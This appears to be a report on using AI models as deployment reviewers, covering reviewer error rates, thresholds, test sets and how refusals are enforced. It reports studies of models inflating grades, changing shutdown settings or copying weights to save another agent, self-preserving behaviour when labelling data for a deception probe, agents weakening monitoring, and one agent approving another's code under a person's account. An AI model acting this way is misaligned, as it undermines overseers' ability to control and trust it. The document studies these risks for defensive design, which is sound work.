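If an AI reviewer blocks deployment, the company may retrain or retire the model under review, and some experiments suggest that the reviewer may resist this. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of another AI agent, and did so more when the two had worked well together. *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently replicated part of this work with five models. In a typical scenario, a model graded another agent's answers knowing that a low grade would cause that agent to be taken out of use,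 and some models inflated the grade. In other scenarios, some models changed the shutdown settings or copied the agent's weights to another server.

The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. For two models the rates came within 10 percentage points of the original, while for Gemini 3 Flash they differed by more than 20. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job, and the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This makes a general reluctance to cause someone's removal a more likely explanation than loyalty among AIs, though a reviewer that inflates marks out of such reluctance is still unreliable.

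The settings were highly artificial. The researchers chose answers that deserved a failing mark, tied the mark directly to the shutdown, and supplied a record that rated the two agents' past relationship out of ten. A reviewer reading the retailer's refund code would see nothing like this, but a model reviewing its own developer's next release would be in a situation closer to the experiments, especially if the documents mention what will happen to the older model.

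*SurvAIval* (2026) tested a reviewer with a stake in the outcome. An agent labelled transcripts used to train a deception probe, a tool for detecting when a model is lying. The agent showed more self-preserving behaviour when the probe would monitor the agent itself than when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Although agents in other scenarios protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves, a company still has good reason not to let a model make the decisions that determine how closely that model will be monitored.

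### Leniency when the verdict has consequences

Even without a relationship to protect, a reviewer may soften its verdict when it knows what the verdict will cause. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Only a short note in the judge's instructions changed. One version had no note, and the other three warned that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

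The largest reported drop came with the deployment note, which Gupta and colleagues had expected to make the judges stricter. One judge's detection rate on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. That judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences. Reading the reasoning would therefore not have exposed the bias, although a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. In the shutdown experiments, by contrast, when the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved to save another agent, it almost always acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and justified what it did.

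The average effect was small. Gupta and colleagues put it at about 3 percentage points, but a simple average of their detailed results gives 2.7 points on one set of safety prompts and only 0.5 on the other. Some of the change was harmless or even useful, because the judges also flagged fewer safe responses on the first set. The judges reviewed short answers to single questions, and none of them was a leading commercial model.

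The finding still matters for deployment reviews because the deployment note resembles what a reviewer might read in a launch ticket. The risk office can write instructions that omit the launch date, the expected revenue and what happens to a refused model. It can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the tests show that every refund reaches the original customer, and have ordinary software refuse deployment if the answer is no. A capable model may guess the purpose anyway, so the office should run some old cases with and without the consequences stated and compare the verdicts.

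### Comparing the options

| Reviewer | Capability | Confidentiality | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Little loss if it is also a leading model | An outside company receives code and test logs, unless the weights are open | Depends on the supplier, which may restrict or withdraw the model |
| Older model from the same developer | Usually weaker | No new company sees the material | Easy until the developer retires it |
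| Specially trained reviewer | Better on familiar faults, uncertain on new ones | Can stay inside the company | Needs past cases with known answers, and a model the company may train |
| Mixed panel | Depends on how the company combines the verdicts | Every supplier sees the material | Needs several contracts |
| Non-AI checks | Limited to faults that someone anticipated | Can stay inside the company | Needs engineers' time |

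**Another developer's model** is the best starting point for most companies, mainly because it is a different model. If the same model reviews twice, both reviews could miss almost the full 10 percent of unsafe deployments. With Kohli's correlations, the share that both reviewers miss is 4.9 percent for two different models from the same developer and 4.5 percent for models from different developers. Using another developer's model also removes any favouritism towards a model from the same developer.

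Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for an AI company than for a retailer, because the outside model's developer may be a direct competitor. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids this problem, but such a model is usually less capable. The most capable models can also be unavailable. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and only for cybersecurity, so a retailer could not have used it to review a refund assistant.

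**An older model** is unlikely to know about its successor's launch, and its mistakes may overlap less with those of a more capable system. However, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider, and underrated stronger ones. The judges treated their own answers as the answer key, so they marked a better answer wrong whenever it differed from theirs. An older reviewer may likewise reject a sound design it doesn't understand, or miss an attack it could not have devised.

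**A specially trained reviewer** usually judges better than the model it started from, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), but one small model got worse after training, probably because it absorbed biases in the training examples. If a company trains its reviewer on its own past approvals, the reviewer may learn the oversights it is supposed to catch. Small models can also be sensitive to wording. In *SLMJury* (2026), one lost 10 percentage points of accuracy when instructed to be lenient and a different one lost 12 when instructed to be strict, while the best small models barely changed. A smaller reviewer may therefore be good enough if the company tests it with several versions of its instructions.

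A mixed panel works poorly if it decides by majority. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge equalled or beat the panel of nine, because weaker judges could outvote it. A panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, since nobody knows in advance which one is best. A safety review can instead let any member block a launch. An unsafe launch then gets through only if every member misses it, and weaker members can't outvote a stronger one that objects. This rule also blocks more safe launches. If two reviewers each refuse 5 percent of safe launches, together they refuse almost 10 percent when their errors are independent and about 7 percent when their errors correlate at 0.5.

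**Non-AI checks**, such as automated tests and fixed rules, fail for different reasons than language models do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for using them alongside AI judges, which tend to reward tidy code and helpful comments and underweight faults that appear only when the program runs. In one example, an AI judge gave a codebase 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave it 2. Comments don't affect the result of a test that runs the program. But a test finds only the faults its author thought to check for, and if the coding model also wrote the tests, they may miss the same faults it left in the code.

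A company can choose between candidates by measuring how much their misses overlap with the current reviewer's on its own past cases. Suppose the current reviewer misses 10 of 100 launches known to be unsafe. Candidate B misses 8, including 7 of those 10. Candidate C misses 14, including only 3 of the 10. B would be the better replacement because it misses fewer launches overall, but C would be the better second reviewer because adding it leaves 3 misses instead of 7. With so few cases, the difference could be luck, so the company should repeat the comparison as it collects more.

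For the refund assistant, the retailer could use a leading model from a different developer than its coding model, and start a new conversation for each review. It should also avoid the model that powers the assistant, because the reviewer will read transcripts containing the thief's hidden instruction, and an instruction that fooled the assistant might fool a reviewer built on the same model. The most valuable addition would be a fixed rule in the payment software that refunds can go only to the card used for the purchase. The rule would stop this theft even if every model missed the flaw, but it would not stop the assistant from refunding the right customer ten times.

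A frontier developer has a harder choice, because its own newest model may be the only one able to understand the system under review. The developer can still use that model to search for problems, since a person can check any flaw it finds. If the model finds no flaws, that is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the two may share blind spots. The developer therefore also needs checks with different weaknesses, such as another developer's open-weight model run in-house, fixed tests written by people, and outside assessors with access to the original transcripts.

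## Measuring the reviewer's errors and setting the threshold for a block

Suppose a company has an independent reviewer and makes 500 deployments a year, of which 20 are unsafe. The reviewer blocks 90 percent of the unsafe deployments and 5 percent of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| Total | 42 | 458 | 500 |

Only 18 of the 42 refusals (43 percent) are correct. A refused deployment is more likely to be safe than unsafe, even though the reviewer is right about 474 of the 500 deployments. False blocks outnumber correct ones because there are 24 safe deployments for every unsafe one. If only 5 in 500 were unsafe, about 15 percent of the same reviewer's refusals would be correct. Approvals are more reliable, since only 0.4 percent of approved deployments are unsafe, compared with 4 percent of all deployments.

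A company can't fill in this table from its own records. It can investigate the 42 refusals, but the 2 misses are among the 458 approvals, and a random recheck of 50 approvals has only a 21 percent chance of including at least one of them. To measure misses, the company needs cases whose correct answer it already knows.

### Building a test set when failures are rare

Past incidents are the most realistic source of such cases. After a serious failure, Amazon's engineers write a report that identifies the change responsible. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to build a test set at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The set contained 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not, which kept the natural rate of about 1 incident-causing change in 20.

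Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, caught 78 percent of the risky changes, but only 16 percent of its flags were right. With the same error rates on a test set that was half risky and half safe, 78 percent of its flags would have been right. A company that tests on a balanced set therefore has to adjust the results for its own rate of unsafe deployments. A conventional statistical model that used 28 measurements of each change, such as the complexity of the code, caught 79 percent of the risky changes, and 93 percent of its flags were right. These figures may be slightly too high, because Kurup and colleagues did not train the model on older cases and test it on newer ones.

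Incident records leave out faults that nobody noticed or traced, so some of the 2,831 "safe" changes may have been faulty. Seeded faults avoid this problem, because the tester puts a known flaw into a sound deployment and submits it for review. The flaw must not go live if the reviewer misses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a safe way to run such a test. Auto mode is an AI reviewer for the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so people may do better in real work.

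A reviewer can also score well on seeded faults by refusing anything that looks unusual. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 102 tasks in which a user asked an agent to run a tool whose code secretly destroyed a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. A reviewer that read only the conversation blocked 62 percent of the safe versions. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a sandbox, it blocked 84 percent of the dangerous commands and only 1 percent of the safe versions. Wu and colleagues designed both the test and the reporting system, so an outside replication would be useful. A similar test for the refund assistant could use two launches with the same launch note, differing only in whether the code sends refunds to the original card or to a card named in an email.

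A company can generate synthetic cases by the thousand, but they may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It missed 17 percent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The two samples cover different kinds of danger, so the gap isn't due only to the synthetic cases being easier. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The real sample also left out actions that nobody noticed, because it included only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

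For cases with no incident and no planted flaw, the company needs experts to judge whether the deployment was safe. When unsafe deployments are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose experts wrongly label 5 of the 480 safe deployments as unsafe, and the reviewer correctly passes all 5. The reviewer's apparent miss rate rises from 2 out of 20, or 10 percent, to 7 out of 25, or 28 percent. Two experts should therefore label each case separately, and someone should examine every apparent miss by hand.

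### How many seeded faults are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer misses a fraction m of faults, its chance of catching n independent faults in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

A reviewer with a miss rate of 9.5 percent still has a 5 percent chance of catching all 30 faults. So a reviewer that catches all 30 could plausibly miss nearly one fault in ten, which in the example would mean 2 unsafe deployments a year. To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the reviewer must catch 299 faults without a miss. When no faults are missed, dividing 3 by the number of faults gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate.

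Thirty versions of the same flaw provide less evidence than 30 independent tests. If the set has five kinds of fault with six examples each, catching all six faults of one kind is no stronger evidence than six correct verdicts on model releases, which are consistent with an error rate as high as 39 percent. The company should concentrate its seeded faults on the kinds that could do the most harm and report the results for each kind separately.

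Real failures accumulate too slowly to replace this work. Even if the company somehow learned about all 20 unsafe deployments in a year and found that the reviewer had missed 2, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

### What published tests found

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, its reviewer for Codex, are close to those in the 500-deployment example. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of actions prompted by injected instructions, which an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Both tests used synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

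The 99.3 percent covers running an attacker's code, stealing passwords and uploading data to outsiders. The figure drops to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be true, but a company can improve any reviewer's score by relabeling missed cases as harmless after seeing the results. The people who write the labels should decide before the test what counts as serious.

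OpenAI measured false blocks less directly. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. But users approve most requests out of habit (97 percent of them in Claude Code, according to Anthropic), so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct.

An independent test in November 2026 gave a very different result. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks and recorded every action sent to their AI reviewers. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of the 84 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a miss rate of 93 percent.

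Most of this gap comes from how the test defined an unauthorised action. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions by the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

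| Agent | Missed, original request | Missed, rules added | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, but these rules came straight from the answer key, and a real company's rules will have gaps. Even so, writing down what a deployment is allowed to do is probably the easiest way to improve a reviewer. Even with the rules, Codex's reviewer in one run rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. If breaking a rule is enough to justify refusal, the reviewer's instructions need to include that explicitly.

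### Why accuracy on code does not carry over to model releases

Reid and colleagues describe software development as the exception among uses of AI agents, because programs can check the work and errors surface quickly. Model releases are rarer than code changes, and the evidence for them is mostly a long argument that no program can check.

Tests of AI reviewers on such arguments are much less developed. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four language models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, for products including a drug infusion pump. Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Instead, one of them rated the 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The models' own scores for the arguments agreed about as often as chance would predict. One model correctly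 flagged that the infusion pump's assurance case had no evidence for a claim about overdoses, but another flagged a claim that did have evidence. All four sometimes missed unsupported claims.

These models are well behind today's, so newer ones may do better. A better test would be to remove a piece of evidence from a sound argument and count how often the reviewer notices, which would give a true miss rate for that kind of fault.

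Measuring agreement instead of accuracy can mislead, even when the numbers look precise. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a government pilot in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. They had no correct scores to compare against, so they set a 5 percent limit on inconsistency between the two reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. If those are shares of bids, the difference is less than one bid, and the true rate for a person and the AI could be slightly above 5 percent.

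A limit like this would be dangerous for safety reviews. In the 500-deployment example, a reviewer that approved everything would miss all 20 unsafe deployments but still pass, because it would disagree with a perfect reviewer only 4 percent of the time. The reviewer that catches 18 of them would disagree 5.2 percent of the time and fail.

Even experts may struggle to supply the right answer for a frontier model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended aims. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition. They also could not tell whether the argument covered the model alone or also its tools and safeguards. They disputed the premise that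 people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. At four person-months each, reviewing 30 releases would take one person ten years.

Seeded faults can also help measure a reviewer's errors. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models would not admit to when asked. The success of its automated investigator depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The behaviour was easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and extra training against confession made it harder to find. A detection rate for one kind of seeded fault is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

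### Deriving the threshold

The comparison of harm and delay that helps decide whether a reviewer may block at all also shows when it should refuse a particular deployment. Let p be the probability that the deployment is unsafe, C the cost of delaying a safe one and L the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Blocking is cheaper on average when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/(C + L).

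If L is fifty times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. (The formula ignores the cost of delaying an unsafe deployment, since the team would have had to fix it anyway.)

In the example, 4 percent of deployments are unsafe. Without a reviewer, the company would do better to block all 500, which would cost 480C in delays, than to release them all, which would cost 20 × 50C = 1,000C. With the reviewer, the total cost falls to 124C, made up of 24C for false blocks and 100C for the two misses. A deployment the reviewer refuses has a 43 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.4 percent for one the reviewer approves, so the company should follow the reviewer's decision in either case.

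The company needs only a rough estimate of L, because following the reviewer is best for any L between 1.3 and 228 times C. If L is below that range, a refusal isn't worth the delay, and if L is above it, even an approved deployment should wait for another check.

When L is uncertain, the company should put its average into the formula, not its most likely or middle value. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10, 50 or 500 times C. The middle value gives a threshold of 2 percent, but the average is about 187 times C, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent. The worst case accounts for most of that average, so changing the middle value to 40 or 60 barely changes the threshold. If the worst case could bankrupt the company or kill someone, even a threshold based on the average is too lenient, because it treats one catastrophe as equal to many small losses that add up to the same amount.

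### Choosing a setting in practice

Many reviewers give a risk score that ranks deployments but isn't a true probability. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an early version of the model that Meta uses to score code changes. Holding back the riskiest 5, 10 and 50 percent of changes caught 18.7, 27.9 and 84.6 percent of those that caused severe incidents. Applying those rates to the 500 deployments gives the following results.

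| Group by risk score | Deployments | Expected unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 25 | 3.7 | 15% |
| Next 5% | 25 | 1.8 | 7% |
| Next 40% | 200 | 11.3 | 6% |
| Safest 50% | 250 | 3.1 | 1.2% |

With a 2 percent threshold, the company should hold back the first three groups, or half of all deployments. In practice, a queue of 250 refusals would make each delay longer, which would raise C and therefore the threshold. Meta varied its threshold with the stakes, holding back the riskiest 5 percent of changes at weekends and up to half when the impact on users would be high. According to Adams and colleagues, each organisation within Meta can now set its own threshold.

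Software teams often choose a threshold by maximising the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe cases caught. Kurup and colleagues did this at Prime Video, where their best model scored 0.846 and another scored 0.815. But F1 ignores the size of the loss from a false flag (C) and from a missed unsafe case (L). The lower-scoring model caught 83 percent of the risky changes, compared with 79 percent for the other, but raised about 20 more false flags. If L is fifty times C, the total loss would be about 1,300C for the lower-scoring model and 1,600C for the higher-scoring one.

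The best setting also depends on how common unsafe cases are. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a strict filter, which on its own missed 6.6 percent of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. If those rates held for the 500 deployments, errors would cost about 107C with the strict filter alone and 172C with both stages. For 10,000 agent actions, 10 of them dangerous, errors would cost about 880C with the filter alone and 125C with both stages.

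### Retesting after a change

A new model or a reworded instruction can invalidate all these measurements. When Yang and colleagues replaced each reviewer's model with a stronger one from the same developer, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks on 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134, so counting only misses would have made the change look better than it was.

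A reviewer's verdicts can vary even when the reviewer hasn't changed. Claude Code's original reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The company should run the old and new versions several times on the same cases, then look at the cases where their verdicts differ, because an improved average can hide new mistakes. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all these attacks, misses fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic.

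Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without its customers having any control over the change. The company should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and otherwise run a small set of known cases through the reviewer every day. If the results move outside limits set in advance, the reviewer should lose any power to approve until it passes a full retest.

### Submissions written to pass

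A reviewer can also become less accurate without changing, because teams learn which submissions it passes. Suppose that after a year they have learned to describe their launches in ways that make it more likely to approve them. Its catch rate drops from 90 to 60 percent, and false blocks fall from 24 to 8. The company sees refusals fall from 42 to 20 and the share that are correct rise from 43 to 60 percent. People there are happier with the reviewer, but it now misses 8 unsafe deployments instead of 2, and the cost of its errors has risen from 124C to 408C.

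Only seeded faults would reveal this decline, and only if they change as the teams' submissions do. A tester should write new faults in the style of recent successful submissions, and should sometimes revise a refused one using the reviewer's reasons, as a real team would. The published figures mostly come from tests without this kind of adaptation. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included an attacker who adapts to the reviewer.

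One defence is to limit what the submitting side can say. Anthropic removes the coding agent's own messages before its reviewer sees a request, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving it, and removes the output of the agent's tools because it may contain hidden instructions. But this filtering can remove evidence the reviewer needs. Yang and colleagues found that once the rules were explicit, adding tool outputs cut misses from 9 to 2 percent, because commands can leave out important facts. For example, a command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show whose job it is. The best compromise is to let the reviewer look up facts such as ownership in systems that the team can't edit.

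The company should also compare each refused submission with the version that later passed. If the code or the test results changed, the team may have fixed the problem. If only the description changed, a person should look at the launch, and both versions should go into the next test set.

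## Making a refusal stop the release

A reviewer's refusal prevents harm only if it stops the release, however carefully the company sets the reviewer's threshold. Banks, hospitals and airlines have used automated gates for decades, and the well-documented failures of those gates show what enforcement requires.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 different stocks. Two British regulators later fined the bank a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the order:

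| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| The trader entered the order | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trader dismissed the soft warnings and confirmed the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocked seven more orders | $7 billion |
| A trading algorithm received the remainder | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

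The order-entry software had shown the trader a single pop-up with 711 messages. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), and the other 646 were soft warnings. The pop-up displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override every soft warning without scrolling down. The trader did so, then clicked "OK" on a second window that gave the total as about $196 billion. The trader took 14 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel, and the incident cost Citigroup $48 million.

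The soft warnings stopped none of the order, and the hard blocks stopped more than half. The rest got through because the hard blocks applied a separate $2 billion limit to each stock, and the average in this order was about $1.3 billion. According to the PRA, a hard block on the total would have stopped the whole basket, and Citigroup's New York desk already had one. Citigroup later cut the limit per stock to $250 million. That is much safer, but 349 orders just below the new limit would still add up to about $87 billion, so limits on individual stocks can't replace a limit on the total order.

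The software also dropped the blocked shares and carried on with the others, although 65 hard blocks in one order were a good reason to stop the whole order. An AI safety reviewer's refusal should stop the entire release. If the reviewer refuses the refund assistant's new payment code and the team launches everything else with last month's payment code, customers get a combination that nobody has reviewed.

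Citigroup also had people watching trades as they happened. One team, covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out nearly all of the alerts it received, and the team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. A company that lets a refused release go live and monitors it closely is relying on the kind of check that failed at Citigroup.

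### A prescription that doctors could hardly force through

Hard blocks can also do harm. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) describes a randomised trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Half of nearly 2,000 clinicians received an alert that blocked any order combining the two. The other half worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

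A clinician could get past the block only by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which happened seven times. After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, which triggered the same rule 148 times without seeing an alert, the figure was 13.5 percent. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

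The hospitals' ethics board at first wondered whether it was ethical to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert. About six months later, it stopped the trial because the alert had disrupted four patients' treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited one and three days for warfarin. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the alerts had involved only 52 patients, so about 1 in 13 had their treatment disrupted.

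The trial can't establish whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers measured prescriptions and not the bleeding that the alert prevented. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* reports that Strom later said hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". Strom gave the example of a pregnant woman whose doctor prescribes isotretinoin, a drug that causes birth defects.

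The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It told clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy, but told those who wanted warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first, with no route for urgent cases. Two of the four problems were delays in warfarin, though with so few cases this could be chance. Still, a gate that can delay something urgent should alert a person automatically, so that a busy user doesn't have to work out whom to call. Someone should also follow up each refusal, because nothing triggers another alert when a patient never receives a drug or a security fix never goes live.

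### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and issues coordinated instructions so that one plane climbs and the other descends.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. With 43 seconds left, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system told the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew followed the system, but the airliner's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what the system had ordered. One of the airliner's pilots twice pointed out the order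 to climb, but the others continued the descent. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

The airline's manual contradicted itself. It gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against the system's orders. Clearer training guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had already told pilots in 1997 to follow the system if a controller contradicted it, and ICAO reminded governments of this after the accident (ICAO 2002). The BFU listed the inconsistent rules among the causes of the accident and recommended making the system's priority explicit.

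The amended procedures in ICAO (2003) require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. They make an exception if compliance would endanger the aircraft, and they rank warnings about stalling, wind shear and approaching ground above the system's orders. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that pilots should follow the system because a controller may not know it has given an order, and because the other aircraft is probably manoeuvring on the assumption that both will comply. FlightGlobal adds that the system has faster and more accurate data than the controller's radar.

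Some blocked agent actions resemble this situation. A command to delete a database takes effect at once, and the person who asked for the work may not know exactly what the agent is about to run, so the reviewer's refusal should prevail until someone has looked at the command. A product launch is different because people usually have days to examine a refusal, and the product can stay offline while they do. The collision-avoidance system also makes a narrow judgement from direct measurements, whereas an AI reviewer makes a broad one and may be wrong. Überlingen therefore supports letting the reviewer's refusal stand during a disagreement, but not making it final.

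A rule about priority also needs enforcement. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, reports a study of a year's radar data from central Europe. Pilots followed only 38 percent of the collision-avoidance system's orders correctly and manoeuvred the opposite way in 34 percent of cases. A second analysis, using a less rigid method, still found that pilots failed to follow 45 percent of the orders correctly. There are good reasons to leave the final action to the pilot in an aircraft, but a company has no such reason to let a product team manually install a release that reviewers have refused.

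### Issuing a credential only after a pass

The most reliable way to enforce a refusal is to make the release depend on something that only a pass can produce. A release credential is a digital permit that the deployment software requires before it puts a version into use. It can work as follows:

1. The build software assembles the release and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the release changes.
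2. The AI reviewer examines that release and the evidence for it. The reviewing service then signs a verdict that names the hash, the evidence, the reviewer's own version and the time.
3. A separate service, which the product team can't control, checks the signature and issues a credential only if the verdict is a pass.
4. The deployment software computes the hash again and installs the release only if the credential matches it.

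A refusal then takes effect without anyone having to obey it. If the reviewer crashes or a message gets lost, no credential exists and the release does not proceed. With a list of forbidden releases, a missing entry would let a dangerous release through.

What the credential covers depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the credential allows | What the verdict must identify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent action | Running one command | The command, its target and the contents of any script it runs |
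| Code change | Merging into the main codebase | The exact revision and the code it will join |
| Product feature | Installing on customer-facing servers | The code, settings, permissions and model version |
| Model release | Loading the model on public servers, or publishing its weights | The weights, standing instructions, tools and safeguards |

Settings belong in the package because they can change a product as much as new code can. If the retailer's reviewer approves a refund assistant that can't read email, and the team later turns on email access, the product has a new risk even though its code hasn't changed. Turning on that access should require its own credential.

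For code changes, platforms such as GitHub already offer a simpler version called required checks, which must succeed before a merge. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample set-up for OpenAI's security scanner. The scan returns one of three codes, which pass the change, block the merge or send the change to manual review. The sample also caps the cost of each scan. Before copying it, a company should find out which code the scanner returns when it reaches the cap, because an unfinished scan must not count as a pass. The company also has to mark the scan as a required check, or a failed scan won't block the merge.

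The product team and its AI agents must not be able to edit the list of required checks, the reviewer's signing key or the deployment rules. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that AI agents have disrupted checks within their reach. The service that carries out the release should therefore enforce the checks, using credentials that the agents never hold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's monitoring of Codex, which runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside an agent's direct control.

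### Approvals under the technical lead's name

An audit at a London startup shows why the reviewer also needs its own identity. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the code changes at Bashi AI, which builds software for analysing loans. Manji, the company's technical lead, was preparing for an outside security audit. The company wanted to use its GitHub records as evidence that someone other than the author had approved every change.

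From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced two conditions for merging into the main codebase. An account other than the author's had to approve the exact revision, and the required tests had to pass on it. All 263 merges the company made by 16 October, not counting automatic updates to outside software, met both conditions. In 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried marks of an agent's work, so the record showed two people when one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval.

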